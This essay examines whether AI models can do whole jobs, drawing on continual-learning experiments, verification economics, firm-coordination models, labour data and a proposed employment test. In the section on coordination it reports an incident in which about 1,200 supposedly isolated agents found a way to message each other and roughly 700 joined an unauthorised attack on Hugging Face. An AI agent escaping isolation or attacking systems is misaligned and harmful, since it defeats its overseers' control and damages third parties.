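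In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the most detailed reply to the June essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed Patel's trouble largely to a lack of skill with the tools. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to make a model useful, Patel could start every session with a collection of such examples. Patel had also complained that Claude Code would undo an optimisation because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as human programmers do. He added that a user could fine-tune the model periodically to fix anything that examples and notes couldn't.

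The suggestion about examples is good for preferences that are visible in finished work. Mowshowitz's answer to the saxophone comparison is less convincing. He was confident that with enough effort he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. Even if he could, he would have done the learning himself, and the Charter definition requires a highly autonomous system.

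Mowshowitz also pointed out how much time and money human learning takes. Some employees aren't profitable for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. He cited Claude's estimate, which he thought reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little under half of this learning happens on the job. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but if it's roughly right, more than half of workers' learning is the sort of preparation that a developer could give a model once.

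Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, commented under Patel's June essay that he and Patel agreed about most things except when this problem would be solved. He put the chance of a solution by the end of 2028 at 50%, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. In his scenario, developers retrain the model every week, and then every day, on data that includes more and more workplace records. Later they find a more elegant method. The weekly retraining would count in favour of (c), since it uses existing methods, but the later method wouldn't.

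Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. He suspected that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current AI judges its own work less reliably than people do, especially when training rewards it for passing its own judgement, and it learns less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considered both to be differences of degree. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that most useful tasks were limited by something other than learning on the job.

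Greenblatt's comment is a good reply to the claim that the two kinds of learning differ in principle, but a difference of degree can still matter a lot. If a new employee needs 100 cases to learn a firm's habits and a model needs a thousand times as many, the model needs 100,000 cases, which a small firm may never have. Greenblatt also agreed with Patel that massive white-collar automation was unlikely without further progress, so his comment doesn't show that spoon-feeding would be enough.

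A commenter on Patel's December essay suggested that a large group of AI agents could make up for this. Tens of thousands of copies would collect experience, notice which skills they lacked, build training environments and update the shared model. They might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a new job faster. The commenter added that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Learning the unwritten rules of a small firm presents the same problem, because there is only one such firm and adding copies of the model doesn't provide more cases to learn from.

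### When one lesson serves every copy

The usual defence of advance training is that teaching a model something is worth the expense when millions of copies of the model use it. Patel accepts this for common tasks in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), writing that what a model learns can be "amortized across billions of sessions", so developers can be extremely wasteful in training and still make money.

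For example, if a lesson costs $1 million and the model uses it in a billion sessions, it costs a tenth of a cent per session. If a lesson at the same price covers the habits of one insurer that handles 2,000 relevant claims a year, it costs $500 per claim in the first year. The defence therefore works well for general skills, such as reading an insurance policy, but badly for local knowledge, such as which manager wants to see which claims. Patel argued in December that people underrate how much of most jobs depends on local knowledge. In 2026 he said the amount depends on the job, and he bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

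Both examples are about sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from a given amount of data. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though the low end of his range gives about a 50,000-fold difference. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, using what Patel estimates is a thousandth or less of the data that Waymo and Tesla needed.

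One objection is that evolution did most of a person's training in advance. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a frontier model's weights. He adds that the gap between people and models persists after pre-training, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

Making the model bigger can reduce the data it needs by only about a factor of ten, while the gap is at least in the thousands. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the standard formula for pre-training, one part of the model's prediction error shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the data grows. The two parts are about equal when a developer balances model size and data efficiently. An infinitely large model would remove the first part, so the second could nearly double without increasing the total error.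 Because the second part shrinks very slowly as data is added, letting it double would save about nine-tenths of the data.

These figures apply to learning by changing a model's weights. Models learn much faster from text in their context window, as Patel saw when a few rewritten paragraphs improved the next suggestion. However, it is hard for them to retain what they learn that way.

### Where a model could keep what it learns

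The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, includes a useful notation for this. It describes an agent at stage n by its weights, θₙ, and by everything its harness has stored, sₙ. New experience, eₙ, changes one or both according to an update rule, U:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

For a released model in an ordinary harness, θ never changes, so anything it learns at work has to go into s.

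The simplest method is a long context, in which the model rereads the whole record of its work each time it acts. Nothing is lost until the session ends or the context fills up. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an eight-hour day is about 21,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would last around nine weeks, though large case files would fill it much sooner. Once the context is full, the harness has to replace the record with a summary or drop part of it.

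A model can do much worse when it loses part of the record of its earlier work. In a test from *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), which used only eight grids per condition, models fired shots at the cells of a grid. With a full record of earlier shots, frontier models wasted at most 0.5% of their shots on cells they had already tried. Without the record, they wasted 77% to 91%, and Claude Opus's average number of hits fell from 6.75 to 0.375. With a partial record, Opus and Claude Sonnet never expressed doubt about which cells they had already fired at. An employee who forgot which invoices she had paid, and didn't know she had forgotten, would be dangerous in much the same way.

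Written notes last indefinitely, because the agent saves lessons to a file and reads them at the start of later sessions. But they contain only the lessons the agent recorded, and more notes aren't always better. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a study of an agent built by IBM, found that the right amount of memory depends on the model and that compressing notes into a checklist removes most of their benefit. The agent's failures were mostly small, recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong contact, and notes seem well suited to preventing those. But Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, doubts that notes alone will ever let AI do whole jobs as well as people.

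If a model can search the firm's files, it can use any old case the firm has kept, and nobody has to decide in advance which lessons matter. The search fails when the relevant precedent doesn't resemble the new case. A claim for a stolen bicycle and one for a flooded cellar may both fall under a rule about phoning elderly customers, but a search for similar claims probably wouldn't connect them.

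Periodic retraining puts the lessons into the weights, where they last until later training overwrites them or the firm changes models. It could capture habits that nobody can put into words. But it needs many examples, it can damage old skills, and the model learns nothing between training runs. Running separate weights for each firm may also be expensive. Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 conversations share the same weights at once, and that a single user with personal weights could need over 100 times as much computing per conversation. Small add-on weights such as LoRA might avoid most of this extra computing, if they can hold enough of the lessons.

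The last method is to update the model's weights during use. One version, called test-time training, trains the model on a small exercise built from the material it is currently working on. The change can last if the operator saves it. However, a bad correction or a malicious document could also leave a lasting change, and an employer would soon be using a different model from the one it tested.

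### Experiments on repeated work

Recent experiments mostly test methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It gave agents 100 related tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after every task. The agents either kept what they had learned and could write reusable instructions for themselves, or had their memory wiped before each task. Memory helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer in both conditions.

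Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept a plain record of earlier tasks and feedback without writing any instructions. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare, the average score rose from about 0.47 out of 1 without memory to 0.57 with this record. Agents that wrote instructions also averaged about 0.57, so the instructions brought no further improvement overall.

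Healthcare accounted for most of the gain. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate on healthcare questions that required an exact answer rose from 32% to 86%, perhaps partly because it learned how the grader wanted answers written. Such learning is shallow, but new employees also have to learn how their boss wants things written.

The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. It has 120 sequences of five assignments across 89 professional roles, and later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items, before it gets the next assignment. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments when it could revise its work once after feedback, and completed 28 of the 120 sequences.

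In those figures, the pass rate falls from 86% on the first assignment to 23% on the fifth, partly because an assignment that the agent never reached counts as a failure. Among the sequences in which it reached each stage, it passed 66% of second assignments, 69% of third, 85% of fourth and 70% of fifth. Experience may have offset the rising difficulty, or the sequences that reached the later stages may have been easier. The researchers say they would need a matched run with the agent's memory reset before each task to measure how much it learned from earlier ones.

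Memory can also make performance worse. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two simulated days as an office intern, with the same kinds of tasks but different details. After feedback on the first day, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both got slightly better at hard tasks and much worse at easy ones. The agents wrote lessons about the steps they missed on the first day, but often failed at different steps on the second. These are old models, so the decline may not apply to current ones. Hints from a person raised GPT-4o's score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas repeated attempts to learn on its own added only 0.04.

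*Learning on the Job* (2026) found a similar difference between instruction and experience. An agent using Mistral Large solved 13 tasks at least once without memory, 16 after learning from experience and 32 after receiving instruction. It also stopped solving two or three of the original 13. The researchers think this was within the range of chance, but they accept that a general rule can fail on a case that only looks similar. The memory remained useful when a different model read it, so a firm might be able to keep its lessons when it changes models.

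Experience can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that repeated a kind of task after the software had changed succeeded only 46% of the time. Success rose to 88% when researchers replaced the agents' own history with a hand-written one that included checking the saved result, because the agents copied the habit. Post-training can also teach models to check their work, as Surge AI's office training did. Teaching this in advance may therefore be more useful than many lessons about a particular firm's software.

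### The first 100 cases

Suppose a home insurer gives the same 100 claims to a new employee and to a model already trained for claims handling. The insurer has ten unwritten rules. For example, handlers phone recently bereaved customers instead of writing, and one manager wants to see every claim involving a certain roofing firm. Each block of 20 claims contains ten ordinary claims and one claim for each rule. A supervisor corrects every mistake.

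The table shows how many claims each might get right. The numbers are invented, but they show why the length of the test matters.

| | Claims 1–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employee | 8 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 79 |
| Model, memory wiped before each claim | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Model with notes | 10 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 69 |

A test of the first 20 claims would favour the model, which gets every ordinary claim right while the employee is still learning the basics. The employee is one claim ahead in the second block and four ahead in the last two. The model with notes has improved a good deal but isn't catching up.

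The difference between the two model rows, 19 claims in this example, measures what the model learned at work. Without the wiped model, an observer might mistake skill from advance training for skill gained through experience. The blocks of claims also need to be equally hard. Guan and colleagues and the *Continual Learning Exam* both put easier work first, so in either case a model could be learning even if its score stays flat over time.

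The most informative measure may be how often each worker breaks a rule after a supervisor has corrected them on it. Each rule comes up four more times after its first appearance, which gives 40 chances to repeat a mistake. Suppose the employee repeats four mistakes (10%), the model with notes repeats 17 (43%), and the wiped model repeats all 40. The insurer should also count the ordinary claims that the model gets wrong because of its notes. In this example, the model with notes gets all ten right in the first block and nine in each later one, because it sometimes applies a new rule to a claim it doesn't cover.

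Supervision also adds to the cost of the work. The model with notes needs 31 corrections over the 100 claims, compared with 21 for the employee. In the last block, the model still needs five, while the employee needs one.

The insurer could then reverse two of the rules and count how many claims each worker needs to process before adapting. It could also test both workers again after a month, using a new session for the model, to see what they retained. The rules should be ones the model couldn't already know. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) warns that an agent that improves at a familiar task may only be recovering knowledge from pre-training, and a model has probably read plenty about how insurers usually behave.

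A developer could also train a model to learn on the job by building hundreds of simulated insurers with different unwritten rules and rewarding the model for asking good questions, keeping useful notes and not repeating mistakes. The reply under Patel's December essay suggested something similar, and *Continual Learning Exam* says that developers could use its tasks this way. This would be ordinary vertical post-training, so success would support (b) without any new method of updating weights. To test whether the training worked, the developer would measure how often the model repeats mistakes at an insurer whose rules it has never practised, both before and after training.

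## Checking whether completed tasks amount to replaced workers

An insurer could train a model that handles most test claims well and still keep nearly all of its claims handlers. The model might make mistakes that somebody has to look for, the handlers might spend half the week on work that no test included, or the model might be able to do the whole job but the insurer hasn't reorganised yet. Only the last explanation is compatible with the model meeting the Charter definition in that occupation, but an outsider couldn't tell which one was right by counting the handlers.

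### How small errors add up

Most tests score one task at a time, but a job strings tasks together. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps, from finding the right policy to sending the payment, and each step depends on the one before. The model does each step correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody catches any of them, the chance that it gets the whole claim right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

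A model that looks excellent on each step would therefore get nearly two-thirds of claims wrong. To get 95% of claims right, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

Correcting errors as they happen makes a large difference. If the model or a colleague fixes nine in ten, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and about 90% of claims come out right. People also make many mistakes, and an experienced handler is probably reliable largely because she notices an odd total before the money goes out.

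Real errors also tend to cluster. If the model fails every step on unusual claims and none on ordinary ones, a model that gets 95% of steps right also gets 95% of whole claims right. Clustering may partly explain why success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall with project length. An employer who knows only the score per step therefore can't tell whether to expect 36% or 95% of whole claims to be right.

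### When an employer would switch

Replacing a worker with AI saves an employer money when

AI cost + checking cost + expected loss from errors < wage

The expected loss is the chance that an error gets past the checks, multiplied by the average cost of such an error. As an invented example, suppose a claims handler costs the insurer $40 per claim and the AI costs $2. Without checks, the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, and each error costs $1,000 on average. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour catches four out of five errors.

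| How the insurer uses the AI | AI | Checking | Expected loss | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer needs 10 minutes | $2 | $10 | $10 | $22 |
| Reviewer needs 40 minutes | $2 | $40 | $10 | $52 |
| Nobody checks | $2 | $0 | $50 | $52 |

The insurer should switch if a check takes ten minutes, but not if the reviewer has to read the whole file again. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because the second and third arrangements would still cost $50 even if the AI were free. The comparison should also include the handler's mistakes. If she gets 1% of claims wrong, those mistakes bring her cost to $50 per claim, still slightly less than $52.

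Employers can meet this condition for many tasks and still be unable to replace a worker. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives an example where replacement does work, in which a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. This is possible because scanning goods is most of a cashier's job and one cashier can easily do another's work.

Other jobs are harder to divide. *After Automation* (2026), an account by Every, a media and software company of almost 30 people, reports that Intercom's agent Fin closed 81 of Every's 202 customer support conversations in one week without a human. The customer service manager kept his job and now spends more time on complex cases and on improving the system that answers the simple ones. A company with one support manager can't cut his job when Fin takes 40% of the conversations, because it still needs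 him for the rest. A call centre with 500 people might cut many jobs at that rate, though probably fewer than 200, because the remaining conversations would be harder.

### Work that nobody can afford to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the cost of checking AI's output central to their theory of AI and work. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing gets cheaper, and the cost of checking the result to fall much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They sort work by these two costs. The examples in this table are illustrations from an insurer.

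| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": working out a payment from receipts | "Runaway risk zone": setting a policy on early settlements whose effects take years to appear |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan zone": repairing the kitchen | "Pure tacit zone": regaining the trust of an angry family |

Their account fits the early history of generative AI quite well. Its first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds.

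In their model, the economy's capacity for measurable work is the time people spend on it plus only the verified part of what agents do:

Lₘ = Tₘ + sᵥ × Lₐ

Here Tₘ is human time, Lₐ is the labour that agents could supply, and sᵥ is the share of that labour that people can verify. A firm that runs 1,000 agents and can verify 5% of their work gets 50 agents' worth of capacity. Effective labour combines measurable work with human steering and judgement. If the two count equally in Catalini and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold increase in measurable capacity with no extra steering raises effective labour only tenfold.

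The assumption that unverified work adds nothing useful is too strong. Managers read a new employee's first hundred files closely, and once they trust the employee, they check only an occasional one. An insurer that checked one claim in 20 would cut its average checking cost from $10 to 50 cents per claim. Sampling can show whether the AI is good enough to trust, but it doesn't stop most individual errors, and the insurer would have to start again with each new version of the model. Catalini and colleagues also doubt that a second AI can take over the checking, because it may miss the same errors as the first.

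They argue that firms may deploy unverified AI anyway, because the firm gets the savings and other people bear much of the harm. Suppose the insurer's customers bear four-fifths of the cost of its errors, perhaps because underpaid customers seldom find out. A claim then costs the insurer $14 with a ten-minute check and $12 without one. It would dismiss its handlers and reviewers even though the work had got worse. The number of workers replaced can therefore overstate what AI can do as well as understate it, so even mass layoffs wouldn't prove that a system outperformed the people who left.

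### When agents have to work together

An AI could outperform every employee of a firm and still perform worse than the firm as a whole. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper by three researchers at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with a main example in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, so a low average in either skill pulls the result down sharply. A coder or writer alone scores 1.8, while an equal mix of the two averages 5 at both skills and scores 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would score 3 overall, which is higher than any of these individuals but lower than any pair of a coder and a writer.

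The second half of their argument concerns coordination, meaning whatever lets workers combine their efforts without losing information or pulling in different directions. Output per worker in a firm of m workers is

F/m = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

L is the firm's competence and y is its average coordination. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The last term represents the difficulty of keeping everybody aligned, which gets worse as the firm grows if y is below 1. Higher competence raises output at every size. Better coordination also increases the best size, which is 1.75/(1−y) − 1. The best firm has six workers when y is 0.75, about 16 at 0.90, and about 57 at 0.97. At 1 or above, the best size has no limit.

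A worker with very poor task scores can be valuable in such a firm. Imas and colleagues add two coordinators who score 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. Each would earn 0.70 working alone, less than any specialist, so they would rank last in a test that scored workers one at a time. In a firm, each earns 2.41 because she makes six other people more productive.

The example then adds AI that can be copied at a fixed cost. If the AI matches the average person in competence and coordination, all 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46% because the extra output lowers prices. If the AI becomes better than every human at both tasks but no better at coordination, the best AI firm still has only about seven copies. If its coordination rises above 1 instead, a single giant firm takes over the larger of the two markets, even though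 the AI is still worse than the best people at each task.

Employment can fall slowly or all at once. In one version, the AI's task scores rise from 3 to 3.4, and mixed firms gradually replace their specialists until none are left. In another, the AI's task scores stay at 4 while its coordination improves. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper and all 12 specialists lose their jobs, with no earlier decline in employment to warn of it.

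Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and they chose the numbers to make the mechanisms clear. Their case that today's agents coordinate badly rests partly on research from 2025, so current models may do better. In one study they cite, groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%.

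They also cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 joined an attack that nobody had authorised. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, which it was from OpenAI's point of view. But hundreds of agents did organise themselves around a shared aim, so it's also some evidence that agents are becoming able to coordinate, even if they don't obey as an employer would want.

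The Charter definition is most naturally read as comparing systems with individual workers, not with the organisations those workers form. Employers pay for the output of teams, so a system could meet the definition without any employer wanting to replace its staff.

### Software as the test case

Software is the best place to look for replaced workers, because AI companies have given models more post-training for programming than for any other occupation, and the customers are unusually keen on new tools. If claim (b) is true and existing weights need only post-training for particular occupations, programmers should be among the first workers replaced.

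Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has been accepted into the company's shared code, so a person or an automated system judged it good enough to use. The figure is self-reported, and it doesn't measure who decided what to build, rejected the bad attempts or was held responsible when something broke.

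Work by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, shows how much that distinction matters. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A simple model can reproduce this gap. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the total work in a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

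1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. The two figures are therefore consistent if writing code is a little over a third of the work and AI doesn't speed up the rest, such as agreeing on a design, reviewing changes and fixing what customers complain about. Activity and releases are crude measures, and 180% is the top of a range, so the 36% is only suggestive. But under these assumptions, even a model that wrote all code instantly would speed up releases by only 56%.

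The downloads are harder to interpret. People may not want much more software than they already have. Another possibility is that more software will be made for small groups. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan speculates that if coding agents become good enough, each team will have software made for its own needs, and software development may move into the firms that use it. Software made for one small team would get few downloads, even if the team found it very useful.

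Reviewing code has become a larger job. By Every's count, people and agents submitted 3,990 proposed changes to the open-source project OpenClaw in the first 16 days of May 2026, or about 250 a day. Kubernetes, one of the most popular open-source projects, received 5,200 in all of 2022. Spending ten minutes on each of OpenClaw's changes would take about 42 hours every day. Presumably, maintainers instead reject many quickly or have another agent check them.

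Similarly, Every's own engineers no longer write code by hand, but the company still hires engineers, who spend their days planning features and reviewing what agents produce. Every concludes that more automation creates more work for experts, and that "there's no tipping point coming where things flip and the jobs are gone". It also argues that someone has to choose the problem and judge the result, which is easy to miss in a benchmark because the problem is supplied in advance.

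This is good evidence about how agents worked in May 2026 at Every, a company enthusiastic about AI, but it's much too confident as a claim about all future models. The company sells software and consulting to people who work with AI, and a growing company of 30 might need more experts under almost any theory of how AI affects jobs. There is also no obvious reason why models couldn't learn to choose problems, at least in routine cases. Still, Every is a useful case because reluctance to adopt AI can't explain why it keeps its engineers. Reluctance also can't explain why the big laboratories keep theirs, and OpenAI's agents still failed to finish most of its two-to-eight-hour research assignments alone.

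### What has happened to programmers

If AI makes programmers much more productive, total spending on them could rise or fall. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that economists "clearly predict" a rise if AI has substantially improved programmers' productivity. He writes that the number of programmers multiplied by their wages has not noticeably risen, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the improvement is large.

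The prediction is less clear than Hanson suggests, because it depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose programmers become twice as productive, the price of software halves, and all the revenue goes to programmers. If buyers then want twice as much software, total pay doesn't change. If they want four times as much, it doubles. If they want only 1.4 times as much, it falls by about 30%. So we'd expect flat total pay if AI had done little, but also if AI had doubled productivity and buyers happened to want twice as much software. Hanson also gives no figures for the claim.

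Freelance programming has shown effects sooner. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hui and others that found reduced demand for freelance writing and coding. A client on a freelance platform can try a chatbot and not post the next job, whereas an employer would have to dismiss somebody. That makes freelance markets a useful early signal, though a small freelance job is very different from a software engineer's whole position.

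### Young workers and slow adoption

In the best-known labour study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare workers in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Tawil reports that in the November 2025 version, they found a 16% relative decline in employment since late 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while older workers' employment hadn't changed. In their August 2026 update, the employment of young workers in these occupations was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the economists don't think AI has replaced workers in general.

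A relative decline doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared. The exposed occupations would be about 19% behind the others if their employment fell by 11% while employment in the others grew by 10%, or if their employment stayed the same while employment in the others grew by 24%. Something other than AI may also have affected the same occupations, for example if technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. Tawil notes that other reputable researchers dispute the effect.

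The pattern of declines across occupations suggests that AI is at least part of the cause. According to Catalini and colleagues, the Stanford researchers found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was stable or growing where people mainly use it to assist their own judgement. A general slump in technology hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

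The employer's condition may help explain why young workers are affected first. A senior colleague already checks a junior's work, so replacing the junior with AI adds little extra checking, whereas replacing the senior colleague would remove the person who checks. If this is right, AI can take over a lot of junior work while still being much too unreliable to work alone, and so does not come close to meeting the Charter's "highly autonomous" standard.

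Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop" in which firms that stop hiring juniors eventually run short of experts, because people become good at checking work by first doing it for years. The shortage would make human checking more expensive and could delay further replacement, unless AI had by then become reliable enough to need less checking.

Most American firms don't yet use AI, let alone replace workers with it. The share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on a consistently worded US Census Bureau question, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, it would reach half of all firms in a little under five years. A firm that uses AI to edit emails presumably counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department, so the figure is a generous estimate of how many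 firms could have replaced workers. It also gives small firms the same weight as large ones.

Imas wrote in November 2026 that AI will likely affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. In the model he built with Koh and Legg, the AI that matched the average person cut wages by at least 30% without anyone losing a job. If he is right, a fall in starting salaries for junior analysts would be an earlier sign of substitution than a fall in the number of junior analysts employed.

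### Weak models or slow employers

We'd expect models to replace workers slowly if the models can't yet do most jobs, or if they can but employers need years to rearrange their work, settle who is liable and get used to the idea. Tawil describes a group of researchers he calls "the patient", who expect AI to take more than ten years to complete many work tasks reliably. They give both reasons, that models are brittle and that organisations are slow.

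Exposure studies don't show whether firms are slow to adopt AI or have good reason not to. Catalini and colleagues cite an "Iceberg Index" in which the skills AI overlaps with account for 11.7% of the value of American wages, about five times the 2.2% for skills where researchers can already observe adoption. Some of this gap may exist because employers haven't caught up. But a model can overlap with a worker's skills without doing the work reliably enough to satisfy the employer's condition, so firms may have been right not to hand over some of this work.

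Four kinds of data would be more informative.

| Data | If models are too weak | If employers are too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking and correcting AI at firms that use it heavily | Stays high | Is already low, or falls quickly with practice |
| New firms with no existing staff | Hire nearly as many people per dollar of sales as old firms | Hire far fewer and take customers from old firms |
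| Freelance markets, where clients can switch at once | Demand holds up for complete, difficult projects | Demand collapses soon after models can do them |
| Reasons that firms abandon trials | Mostly errors and rework | Mostly law, security, cost of integration or staff resistance |

The first row is the most direct, because firms that already use AI everywhere have little left to adopt. As of May 2026, Every's report that agents need constant maintenance is some evidence of weakness in the models. Imas and colleagues describe a labour market today with leaner startups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work. This suggests that models can take over some jobs but not those that coordinate the rest. Demand for freelance coding had already fallen by 2024, but low scores on the Remote Labor Index make it unlikely that clients could have given most complete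 projects to AI.

Abandoned trials would need careful reading, because people often describe a weakness in the model as a problem with adoption. A manager may blame integration when the model couldn't cope with contradictory files. It helps to ask whether a competent new employee working remotely would have met the same obstacle. A rule that only licensed lawyers may sign a document would also stop an unlicensed employee, so that obstacle is outside the model. Unwritten customs and badly organised folders delay a new employee for only a few weeks, so if they permanently stop a model, the weakness is in the model.

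### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think the question of when AI will reach AGI gets too much attention. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose arrival was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They think no capability threshold will be that obvious, and that crossing one won't suddenly change the economy. They expect people to recognize a system as transformative only afterwards, if at all.

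They base this on how earlier technologies spread. Narayanan says AI has to pass through four stages. Models gain abilities, companies turn these into products, early users work out how to use the products, and finally organisations restructure around them. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software. His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and changed nothing else, which didn't work very well. They took about 40 years to discover that they could deliver electric power wherever they needed it and lay out the whole factory around an assembly line.

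Narayanan and Kapoor also expect workers to move to tasks that AI hasn't taken over, which is another reason to fix the wage weights in a particular year.

A defender of (a) or (b) can accept nearly all of this. A model that could do most jobs better than the people in them would meet OpenAI's Charter definition even if no firm used it. By the same reasoning, the fact that 78% of American firms weren't using AI is not evidence against (a), since a firm that has never tried a model can't report that the model failed.

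This reply is right, so employment figures alone can't refute the claim. But anyone who relies on the difference between ability and adoption also can't cite the easiest evidence that AGI has arrived, such as layoffs or OpenAI's revenue. They need direct evidence that the systems do whole jobs well. In software, where adoption is furthest along, the evidence so far is that models write most of the code at one leading company while people still do much of the rest of the work.

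The electric factory also shows why the definition is hard to apply. An electric motor was only a slight improvement in a steam-age factory but a large one once the factory was redesigned. A claims model might likewise do poorly as a direct substitute for one handler but very well in a department that the insurer had rebuilt around it, with cleaner files, simpler policies and fewer exceptions. If rebuilding is allowed, the model's prospects are much better, but the cost of rebuilding then belongs in the adaptation budget along with the cost of training.

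## Designing a test that would settle the question

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do most jobs is to have it try them. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early researchers, proposed this in 2005 and called it the employment test. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, notes that Nilsson first required programs to perform these jobs and later only to have the potential to automate them.

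Ben Mann's economic Turing test is a more recent version. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he suggests a trial of one to three months per job and a "market basket" of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. A decisive test needs more detail than he gives. He says the exact thresholds don't matter much, but they matter a lot if two people who disagree have to accept the result.

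### Terms to fix beforehand

The two sides should first agree to count computer work by whole jobs, which sets the pass mark at more than half of the wages in remote-capable occupations.

Next, the two sides name a model and a date, for example GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026. An auditor records a hash of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and checks it every month. OpenAI would have to cooperate and promise to keep the model running until the trial ends.

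The testers should choose the occupations by lottery, because existing tests leave out so much work. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, the broadest agent benchmark covers 47.8% of work activities, and all the benchmarks the paper examined together cover 56.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes wages for 830 occupations. The testers could remove those that people can't do remotely and draw 50 from the rest, giving each a chance proportional to its total wages. If claims adjusters count as remote-capable, their total wages of $26 billion a year would give them about a one-in-four chance of appearing. Because the draw favours well-paid and common occupations, the results need no further weighting. The share of draws that the model passes is an estimate of the share of remote-capable wages earned in occupations it could pass. The draw has to come after the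 freeze, so that nobody can prepare the released model for the chosen occupations.

The adaptation budget could be $10 million per occupation. At the low prices estimated earlier, 2,000 training exercises would cost $6.8 million including computing, which leaves some money for software copies and expert advice. A defender of (b) could fairly object that this buys only a few times as much practice as models have had in published studies. If the model fails, the testers could pick ten of the 50 occupations at random and spend $150 million on each. Ten occupations are too few to estimate a share of the economy, but the testers would learn whether fifteen times the money turns failures into passes.

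I'd let defenders of the claim choose the team that trains the model and sceptics choose the auditors, so that each side controls the part it would otherwise complain about.

### Three months of real work

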